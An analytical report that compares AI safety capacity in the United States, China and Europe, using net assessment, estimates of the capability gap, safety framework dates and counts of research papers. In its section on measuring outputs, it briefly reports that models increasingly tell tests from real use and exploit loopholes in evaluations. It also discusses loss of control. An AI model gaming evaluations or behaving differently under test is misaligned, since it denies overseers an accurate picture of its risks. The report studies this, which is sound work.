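# Comparing the capacity of the United States, China and Europe to make AI safe

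## What net assessment is and what counts as safety capacity

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or unintended behaviour. Companies, universities and governments all do some of this work, and their shares differ between the United States, China and Europe. Europe here means two jurisdictions, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which have separate laws and public bodies.

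Most comparisons of the United States, China and Europe deal with capability, which is what an AI system can do, as measured by tests of its performance on tasks. Safety capacity is the people, institutions, rules and willingness with which a country can detect, reduce and respond to dangers from its AI systems. A country can have much more of one than the other. A safety lag is the time or distance by which safety capacity trails capability, within one country or between two.

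Chip counts and benchmark scores will not reveal such a lag. Defence planners had a similar problem during the Cold War, when totals of tanks and missiles were little help in predicting who would prevail, and the Pentagon developed a method to address it.

### The Pentagon's method

Net assessment compares rivals' strengths, weaknesses, trends and interactions over time, including how each side judges the balance. Bracken (2006) explains in *Net Assessment* that "net" has the same meaning as in net profit, because the analyst takes both sides' actions into account and looks at what is left. Its main developer was Andrew Marshall, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He was the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, from 1973 to 2015.

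Marshall wanted his staff to diagnose problems and leave the remedies to others. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, reports four questions from Marshall's 1973 memorandum: whether the United States had a problem, how large it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. To answer them, an assessor studies long-term trends, each side's doctrine (how it means to use its forces), the asymmetries between the two sides, and scenarios of how the balance might change over twenty years or more.

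Skypek contrasts this with the work of "bean counters", who predict the outcome of a war from the size of the forces. Marshall's favourite rebuttal was the fall of France in 1940, when the Germans routed an opponent of roughly equal strength because they had found new ways to use their forces. Organisation also matters because large bureaucracies divide problems among departments with their own interests. Bracken argues that much Soviet weaponry made more sense as the product of influential design bureaus than as part of a plan against America.

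The balance between countries also changes over time. Bracken notes that China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, though the change in any single year was small. People tend to notice such shifts late. In 1941 the journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in six countries and wrote that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, but Japan proved him wrong within months.

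In the 1950s American estimators assumed that the Soviet Union would build a large fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States had. The feared "bomber gap" never appeared, as The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) recounts. Analysts call this common error mirror-imaging. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus looked at Soviet spending instead. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), they concluded that the German invasion had left Soviet planners inclined to invest heavily in air defence, which had its own powerful military service.

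Marshall's office later applied that insight to the B-1 bomber, which President Carter had cancelled in 1977, partly because American missiles seemed to make it unnecessary. The office pointed out that the Soviets would respond to the bomber with still more air defence, which would cost them far more than the bomber would cost the United States, and the Reagan administration revived the programme in 1981. Andrew Krepinevich reports in *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* that the Soviets spent around ten times as much on air defence as the United States spent on bombers. That ratio does not show how much of the Soviet spending the B-1 caused, since the Soviets were already spending heavily on air defence.

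Krepinevich once worked for Marshall, and much of what the public knows about the method comes from people who practised it or worked with those who did. Most of the office's assessments remain classified, so outsiders cannot check how accurate they were. An early critic, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 1973 that the concept was ill-defined. Bracken calls it a practice rather than an art or a science.

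Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025, in a memo that reassigned its employees and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, 2025). Krepinevich objected that a rebuilt office would lose the independence that had made its dozen or so people, with a research budget of roughly $20 million, worth having. Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, at a lower rank and with less money. The Pentagon's register, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), still listed the director's post as disestablished as of June 2026. Either the register is out of date or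 the office came back without its old directorship.

### AI models, their makers and their dangers

The second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

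American companies build the most capable models, with Chinese companies some months behind. The leading American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, and Meta. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM), Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The European Union's best-known developer is Mistral AI in Paris. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the United Kingdom but an American parent company, so it counts as British in a tally of researchers and American in a tally of firms.

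Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Discussions of malfunction often use the terms "alignment" and "loss of control". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of programming its aims directly, so it may learn an aim that is close to the intended one but different. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system, and poor alignment is one possible cause.

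How a company releases a model affects who can study, change or withdraw it. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have released leading models this way. Outside researchers can examine an open model closely, but users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can still correct or withdraw the model.

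Much of the public evidence on company behaviour comes from system cards and frontier safety frameworks. A system card reports how a developer tested a particular model and what risks it found. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models.

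### The five parts of safety capacity

A country's safety capacity divides into five parts:

- *Research* supplies the methods, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, training techniques that reduce it, and tools for examining what happens inside a model.
- *Company practice* is what developers do with those methods on their own products, and how much of it they disclose.
- *Government testing* is the state's ability to examine a model for itself instead of taking the developer's word.
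- *Incident reporting* is the collection and study of failures after release, so that a fault which one company has met does not surprise the next.
- *The power to halt* is the authority and the technical means to stop a model's training or take it out of use.

Weakness in one part of safety capacity can waste strength in another. For example, a government laboratory may find a serious fault in a model but have no legal way to keep the model off the market, or a regulator may have broad powers but no staff who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

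Each part of the assessment needs to consider inputs, outputs and will separately. Inputs are people, money and computing power. They are the easiest to count and so the most tempting to use, but they have the same weakness as the tank totals of 1940. The output that matters is a safer model. Will is readiness to act despite serious drawbacks, such as a delay that would give a competitor the lead. A company might employ a large safety team, produce a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, and still launch the next model over the team's objections.

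| Part | Inputs | Outputs | Will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, grants, computing power | Methods that make models safer | Funding safety work when capability work pays better |
| Company practice | Safety staff, time for testing | Models with fewer dangerous behaviours | Delaying a launch after bad results |
| Government testing | Technical staff, access to models | Faults repaired before release | Pressing findings that a company dislikes |
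| Incident reporting | Reporting rules, investigators | Fewer repeated failures | Admitting to failures |
| Power to halt | Legal authority, means of shutdown | A dangerous model out of use | Acting against a national champion |

Outputs are the hardest of these to measure. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of a safe model than it looks. Will is mostly hard to observe until a decision requires sacrifice, and there have been few such decisions. Analysts rely on inputs and published documents because they have nothing better.

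Marshall's habits of mind help here, especially his attention to asymmetry. A developer in China must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before legally launching it. In most other places, as Bengio and colleagues observe, managing the risks of advanced models is still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. Counting voluntary company policies will therefore make the United States look better and counting official approvals will make China look better, but we can't tell from either count which country would catch a dangerous model sooner.

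### Where the military analogy fails

Skypek writes that net assessors regard relations between states as inherently competitive. This assumption suits missiles, because a rival's missile force threatens you more the better it works. But a rival's safety work may protect you, since if a model escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a biological weapon, the damage could spread beyond the country that trained it. Subtracting one side's safety capacity from the other's, as one might with warheads, therefore produces a number with no clear meaning.

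The logic of the B-1 is also reversed for AI safety. The United States benefited because the Soviet Union spent heavily on air defences that did not work. If China spends heavily on making its models controllable, Americans and Europeans are better off if it succeeds. But work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, to armies as well as hospitals, so some safety research does add to a rival's strength.

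Ownership also differs. States control their missiles, but private companies build most frontier models. Much of what counts as American safety capacity is inside a few firms, and a change of management could alter their priorities. Whichever of the three has the strongest safety capacity may still have too little for its own models, which may also be the most capable and the most dangerous. How far safety capacity lags behind the models in each place therefore deserves as much attention as how the three rank against each other.

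### Anquan and the counting of "safety"

Language complicates any count that includes China, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and covers accidents, cyberattack and threats to political order. English usually separates safety from security, but the boundary is not firm. The British government's testing body, for example, is now called the AI Security Institute. German also has a single word for both, *Sicherheit*, but the Chinese usage is distinctive in its political content.

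In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, doubts this, pointing to a standard that China's Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 with input from ten of the signatories.

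The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks match international lists. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Colville tested the standard's effect by asking three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered only assurances about the government's care for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's named some programmes and added official language about national unity. One question to three models is a small test, but it shows how an answer that a Chinese examiner would pass as safe can look like censorship to a Western one.

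Singer and Colville may both be right. A company can test for both political offence and help with biological weapons, and use the same word for both. But a total doesn't show how much of the work addresses each danger. A hundred Chinese papers on *anquan* might deal with loss of control, network security or keeping a chatbot from discussing Taiwan, and a high pass rate on a Chinese safety test may reflect any mixture of these. Western totals have the same problem to a lesser degree, because "safety" in English can cover offensive language and bias as well as catastrophe. Chinese and Western figures can be compared only after someone sorts them by type of danger.

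## The capability gap, and how to measure a safety lag behind it

A country that reaches a dangerous capability later than its rival also needs the matching safeguard later. If Chinese models trail American ones by eight months, a Chinese safety measure introduced eight months after its American counterpart applies to models of about the same strength. Measuring a safety lag between countries therefore starts with estimating the capability gap.

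### Estimates of the gap between America and China

The most recent estimate comes from Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry. In November 2026 he wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, and that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the six-to-nine-month figure. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the same range in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

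Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale. For each day, the group takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest gap followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

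For early 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a close substitute for the gap between Chinese and American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American models do not. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average distance was eight index points, which seems too many for four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The likely explanation is that the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can be only a few months behind the last model it matched and still score far below the new one.

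CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, using the results of many models on many tasks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability matched that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

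Other estimates use percentages. The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, reported a gap of 2.7 percent in March, according to the summary in Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). It compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the leading Chinese model, on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, calculated a gap of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

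These percentages, which make the gap look tiny, mean very little on a rating scale like Arena's. In July, Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) gave 1,679 points to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and 1,631 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Kimi K3's lead of 48 points is 2.9 percent. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of that size means winning about 57 percent of direct comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.8, but the predicted share of wins would not change. A percentage also doesn't show how many months the follower needs to catch up.

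The shortest estimates of the gap, measured in months, are also for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and combines the results in an index, ranked it third in the world after its release in July. By September it had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that the gap at the time of the release was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index but about three times as long on Epoch's, at 4.4 to 5.3 months, using a preliminary score for Kimi K3.

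### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro performed like American models about two months old. CAISI found a lag of eight months by adding tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, with 97 percent against 100 on one set, but scored only 44 percent against 78 on translating software between programming languages. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

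Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. It led the world in front-end coding but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. scaling01 noted that an American model seven months older did better on FrontierMath. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and to tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. This weighting favours what Kimi K3 does best.

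The gap that matters for comparing safety is in the capabilities that create danger. A Chinese model that matches American ones at designing web pages doesn't yet need the safeguards of a model that can break into computer networks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks.

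Unreleased models are another source of error. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so a comparison of public models in March would have missed it. "The gap" can also mean two things. Nearly everyone reports the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release (range roughly nine to fourteen). The backward-looking gap at the time was about five months.

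Both American and Chinese developers may be keeping models secret. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models they have not shown anyone. Nobody outside the companies and their governments can say which country's hidden models are further ahead of its public ones.

A gap measured in months also leaves out computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months of research. With more chips, a country can run more experiments at once and use more copies of a finished model. Two countries with equally good models could therefore still differ greatly in what they can do with them, including in safety research.

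The gap also depends partly on what American companies do. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that China derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies slowed down, China would have fewer new models to distil, and its progress might slow too. So a gap measured while both sides move at full speed is a poor guide to what would happen if one side paused.

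Excluding the percentages and the Artificial Analysis figure, most estimates with a published method fall between four and eight months. Wang's estimate of six to nine months is at the upper end of that range, but it is the only one from late 2026, and both countries have released stronger models since July. Wang's figure is a reasonable working estimate, but not a measurement.

The amount of progress made in a month also varies. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year and that the frontier has advanced by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. At those rates, a six-month gap used to be about three points and is now about seven, so a safety team that is six months late has more than twice as much new capability to deal with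 as before.

### Where Europe stands

Epoch AI's scores put Mistral AI behind both American and Chinese companies in May 2025. Mistral Medium 3, released that month, scored about 135. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored nearly 137, which puts Mistral about eight months behind the American frontier at that time. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139. The comparison is highly uncertain because Mistral's score could plausibly be anywhere from 125 to 136. A result from May 2025 is also weak evidence about late 2026, but more recent rankings give no sign that Mistral has caught up. The Associated Press named no European company among those with models ranked above Kimi K3 in September.

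Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. Epoch lists its models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 a month later, so Britain was at the frontier if DeepMind is included. Otherwise, Britain has no developer to place in the ranking. A single figure in months for "Europe" would average DeepMind, which was at the frontier but may not count as European, with a French company well behind the leaders.

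### Three ways to define the lag

A safety lag can be calculated from dates or from effort:

- *Within a country:* the date a safety measure appears minus the date the capability that needs it appears.
- *Between countries:* the date the measure appears in one country minus the date the same measure appears in the other.
- *As a ratio:* the effort a country puts into safety divided by the effort it puts into capability.

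The lag within a country is the most relevant to safety, because it measures how long people live with a danger before a safeguard is in place. It can be negative if developers prepare the safeguard in advance. It is hard to decide which safety measure each capability requires. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon clearly needs tests of its biological knowledge, but people disagree about how capable a model must be before its developer needs a plan for loss of control.

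The lag between countries avoids that judgement and needs only two dates. Its weakness is that it penalises a country for having weaker models. A country with no advanced AI could wait for years without putting anyone at risk from its own models, and would still have an enormous lag. Subtracting the capability gap corrects for this. Let S be the date of a safety measure and C the date of the capability that needs it, with 1 for the leading country and 2 for the follower. Then

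(S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁) = (S₂ − C₂) − (S₁ − C₁)

The left side is the lag between the countries minus the capability gap. The right side is the follower's domestic lag minus the leader's. The difference is how much longer the follower went without the safeguard than the leader did. Zero means both went without it for equally long, which may still be too long.

The ratio of safety work to capability work doesn't involve dates. If a company has 1,000 researchers and 50 of them work on safety while the rest work on capability, its ratio is 50 to 950, or about 0.05. The same ratio can be calculated for money, computing power or research papers, and papers are the easiest to count across countries. But the ratio doesn't show scale. If America has seven times China's computing capacity and both devote the same share to safety, America does seven times as much safety computing. Whether that matters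 depends on the kind of work. A training method that makes models more honest has to be invented only once, so total effort matters more than the ratio. Testing has to be repeated for every new model, so the effort should grow with the number and strength of the models, which makes the ratio more informative.

### A worked example: frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks suit the calculation because they have publication dates. METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Companies began to adopt the frameworks that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the same month.

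DeepSeek posted a comparable policy on its website on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The two documents are 39 months apart. Subtracting a capability gap of six to nine months leaves 30 to 33 months, which looks like strong evidence that China is much slower on safety than on capability.

The lag is roughly half as long if it is measured using a Chinese document of this kind that came before DeepSeek's policy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It appeared 22 months after Anthropic's, and subtracting the same capability gap leaves a safety lag of 13 to 16 months.

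The capability gap of six to nine months is an estimate for late 2026, but the formula requires the gap in the capability that made the safety measure necessary. Suppose a developer needs a framework once its models are as strong as GPT-4. American developers reached that level in March 2023, and Chinese developers surpassed it 14 months later, in May 2024. On that assumption, the United States went six months without a framework, while China went 14 months if the Shanghai document counts and 31 months if only DeepSeek's does.

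| Chinese document | Months after Anthropic's | Minus a gap of 6 to 9 months | Minus the 14-month gap for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | 22 | 13 to 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | 39 | 30 to 33 | 25 |

Estimates of the safety lag range from 8 to 33 months. Most of that spread comes from the choice of document, which changes the result by 17 months, while the choice of capability gap changes it by at most eight. Better benchmarks would therefore do little to narrow the range. It would help more to agree on whether a framework from a research institute is equivalent to one from a company that sells a leading model. The Shanghai framework did not bind DeepSeek or any other company, which is a reason not to treat the two as equivalent, but it did give Chinese developers a detailed local example to follow once it was published.

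The figures in the table also depend on the starting date. Anthropic was the first company to act, so counting from September 2023 compares China with the quickest American developer rather than a typical one. The count could instead start in May 2024, when, according to METR, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. That would take eight months off every figure and reduce the lowest to zero.

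When METR updated its list in December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Google DeepMind in London, but none had its headquarters in the European Union or China. The EU's lag was therefore at least 27 months and still growing. By then, however, the EU had published an AI Act code of practice under which signatories should define risk levels for their models. Measuring the lag by the dates of company policies leaves out safeguards introduced through public rules.

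These are the dates of documents, and a company's practice may start earlier or later. In September 2025 Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a report by the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of what the company tested, but if it is right, DeepSeek was doing some of the work at least fifteen months before it published a policy. Sarah Sun, director of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, told Digitimes that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Experts also told the newspaper that official caution in Beijing leads Chinese companies to keep such information private. A late document may therefore reflect secrecy as much as a lack of safety work.

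The error can also run in the other direction, because a company can publish a policy and then ignore it. Liu (2026) reported on DeepSeek's policy in a Chinese business newspaper article, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and doubted whether AI companies in general will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. That doubt applies to Anthropic's policy too.

Followers can also copy earlier frameworks. DeepSeek's policy refers to categories of unacceptable risk from the second version of the Shanghai and Concordia framework, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The first companies to write a framework had to work out what to test for and where to set the thresholds. Later ones can read a dozen published examples and write their own in far less time, so a gap of 39 months between two documents doesn't mean that the follower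 has 39 months of work left. Testing is harder to copy, because a company that borrows a threshold for how much a model can help with biological weapons still needs people who know enough biology to tell whether its own model has crossed it.

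## Who does safety research, and how much of it

Safety researchers' published papers are easier to count than other evidence of their work. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### Papers by country

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at American organisations wrote or co-wrote 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety, 21 percent of the world total. China came second with 6,772.

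| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth from 2019 to 2024 | Highly cited safety articles | Share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |

China was closer to the United States at the end of the period than the six-year totals suggest. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. At the same rates, China would have caught up in 2025.

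"Highly cited" articles are the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations. The American lead is wider among these, at 30 percent to China's 16, mostly because the United States publishes more safety articles. About 13.9 percent of American safety articles are highly cited, compared with 13.5 percent of Chinese ones. The gap is larger in AI research as a whole, at 16.4 percent to 13.0.

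The United States still leads in the most heavily cited safety research. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation, with 145 against 126 for Carnegie Mellon and 119 for Google. But Google's average 540 citations each, and Tsinghua's average 163. Citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a method that every developer quietly adopts may be cited less than a popular survey article.

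### What ETO counts as safety

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. CSET staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept each rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles it picked out were about safety. It used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the results, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. The classifier sometimes picks out articles unrelated to safety, as ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges, so all the counts are estimates.

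The definition is deliberately broad. It covers alignment and the monitoring of AI systems, as well as bias, explainability and robustness (a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs). A paper on whether a car's camera can recognise a stop sign in fog counts as much as one on whether a language model deceives its testers. In an earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the notable clusters of papers dealt with data poisoning, fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, none of which is mainly about loss of control.

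ETO's definition excludes some work that uses the word "safety". It leaves out most research on privacy and on public policy, as well as the use of AI to solve older problems such as crime or computer intrusion. A Chinese author might call some of this excluded work *anquan*.

The count also misses most research in Chinese. According to ETO's *Documentation*, Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications hard to obtain, so ETO counted only articles with an English title or abstract. China's total is therefore too low by an unknown amount.

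Europe's total is uncertain because ETO counts an article once for every country where one of its authors works. A paper from Munich, Paris and Milan counts once each for Germany, France and Italy. Those three countries' totals add up to 4,794 articles, but the number of distinct articles could be as low as 2,588 if every French and Italian article also had a German author. The smaller member states would add more, but none is among the ten countries ETO lists. Under the same rule, a paper from Tsinghua and Stanford counts for both China and the United States.

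### A specialisation index

Raw totals partly reflect how much a country publishes about AI of any kind. A specialisation index corrects for this:

index = (share of the world's safety articles) / (share of the world's AI articles)

A country's index is its share of AI safety articles divided by its share of all AI articles, so an index of 1 means the two shares are equal. The United States produced 21 percent of safety articles and 14 percent of all AI articles, which gives it an index of 1.5. China produced 12 percent of safety articles and 25 percent of all AI articles, so its index is 0.48.

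ETO's rounded percentages are too imprecise for smaller countries. Britain's "4 percent" could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5. It is more accurate to divide each country's safety articles by its AI articles, and then divide the result by the same fraction for the world. Based on ETO's figures, there are about 56,000 safety articles among 1.84 million AI articles worldwide, or roughly 3.1 percent. The table's AI totals come from ETO's page on the whole field, which draws on the same database.

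| Country | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles as a share of these | Index | Index for highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| France | 40,424 | 2.9% | 0.9 | not in top ten |
| Italy | 42,216 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| China | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

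An American AI article is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. This fits the view that safety trails capability by more in China, but a low index can also come from an unusually large amount of other research. China publishes 76 percent more AI articles than the United States. Much of this comes from big technical universities such as Harbin Institute of Technology, which rank high for AI but are not among the leading organisations for safety. At Tsinghua, safety makes up 4.1 percent of AI articles, close to the American average. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that Chinese researchers focus more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision. A paper on face recognition, for example, lowers China's index even though it has little to do with frontier models.

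From 2019 to 2024, China's safety output grew 365 percent and its AI output 119 percent, so the share of its AI articles about safety slightly more than doubled. The American share rose by about a quarter. If growth was steady, an American AI article was more than four times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety in 2019, and about two and a half times as likely in 2024.

The missing Chinese-language articles could move the index in either direction, because they are absent from both the safety count and the total AI count. The true index is above 0.48 if safety makes up a larger share of AI articles in Chinese journals than of Chinese authors' AI articles in English, and below 0.48 if the share is smaller.

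Britain has a prominent role in AI safety policy, but surprisingly, its researchers write about safety no more than the world average, and less than average among highly cited articles. This is partly because Britain does very well in highly cited AI research generally, so its safety research is compared against a high baseline. Germany's higher figure may be partly due to its manufacturers, since robustness matters a great deal in cars. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, is the only European firm among the ten companies with the most safety articles.

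ETO's earlier edition, for 2017 to 2022, allows an index for Europe as a whole because it pooled European authors, so an article written across several European countries was counted only once. Europe had 19 percent of safety articles and 17 percent of AI articles, an index of 1.1. The same edition gives 2.2 for the United States and 0.48 for China. ETO did not say in that edition which countries it counted as European, so Europe's figures may include Britain.

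The American share of safety research falls from 40 percent to 30 and then to 21 across these editions, but most of that fall is probably not real. The first edition counted about 30,000 articles, so the American total was about 12,000. The latest edition replaces two older years with two newer ones, and American output was growing, so the total should have risen, but it is slightly lower. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which could explain such a change. China's share was 12 percent in all three editions.

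### Research that companies keep to themselves

ETO counts only public research, and it warns that companies may never write up some of their work. The omission looks serious for frontier AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both missing from ETO's ten leading companies for safety research. ETO therefore counts at most 76 articles for each, the total for tenth-placed Baidu. Both companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites, where a database of scholarly articles can easily miss it.

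In absolute terms, this gap in the data probably leaves out more American work than Chinese or European work, since the United States has more frontier developers and they have run safety teams for longer. Chinese companies also keep some work private, as the reports of DeepSeek's undisclosed risk evaluation suggest, but there is little sign that they are withholding research on the same scale. In the European Union, Mistral AI is the only developer with a model near the frontier, so there is less research to withhold.

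The effect on the specialisation index is harder to predict, because companies also withhold capability research and have stronger commercial reasons to do so. A firm that publishes its safety findings but keeps its training methods secret will look more focused on safety than it is. The six American firms in ETO's top ten devote about 7.5 percent of their AI articles to safety, compared with about 4.1 percent for the three Chinese firms on the list, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Both figures are well above the national averages, and selective publication may be partly why.

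Hidden research is unlikely to overturn the main result for China. China would need roughly 7,300 more safety articles to bring its index up to 1. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together published 363 in six years, so the hidden research would have to be about twenty times as large as that.

Unpublished research also does less good. If Anthropic finds a better way to detect deception and tells nobody, its own models may become safer, but developers in Hangzhou and Paris will have to discover the method themselves. Published research spreads across borders, so China and Europe benefit from much of the American total in the table. Counting by country is therefore a better measure of who produces safety methods than of who can use them.

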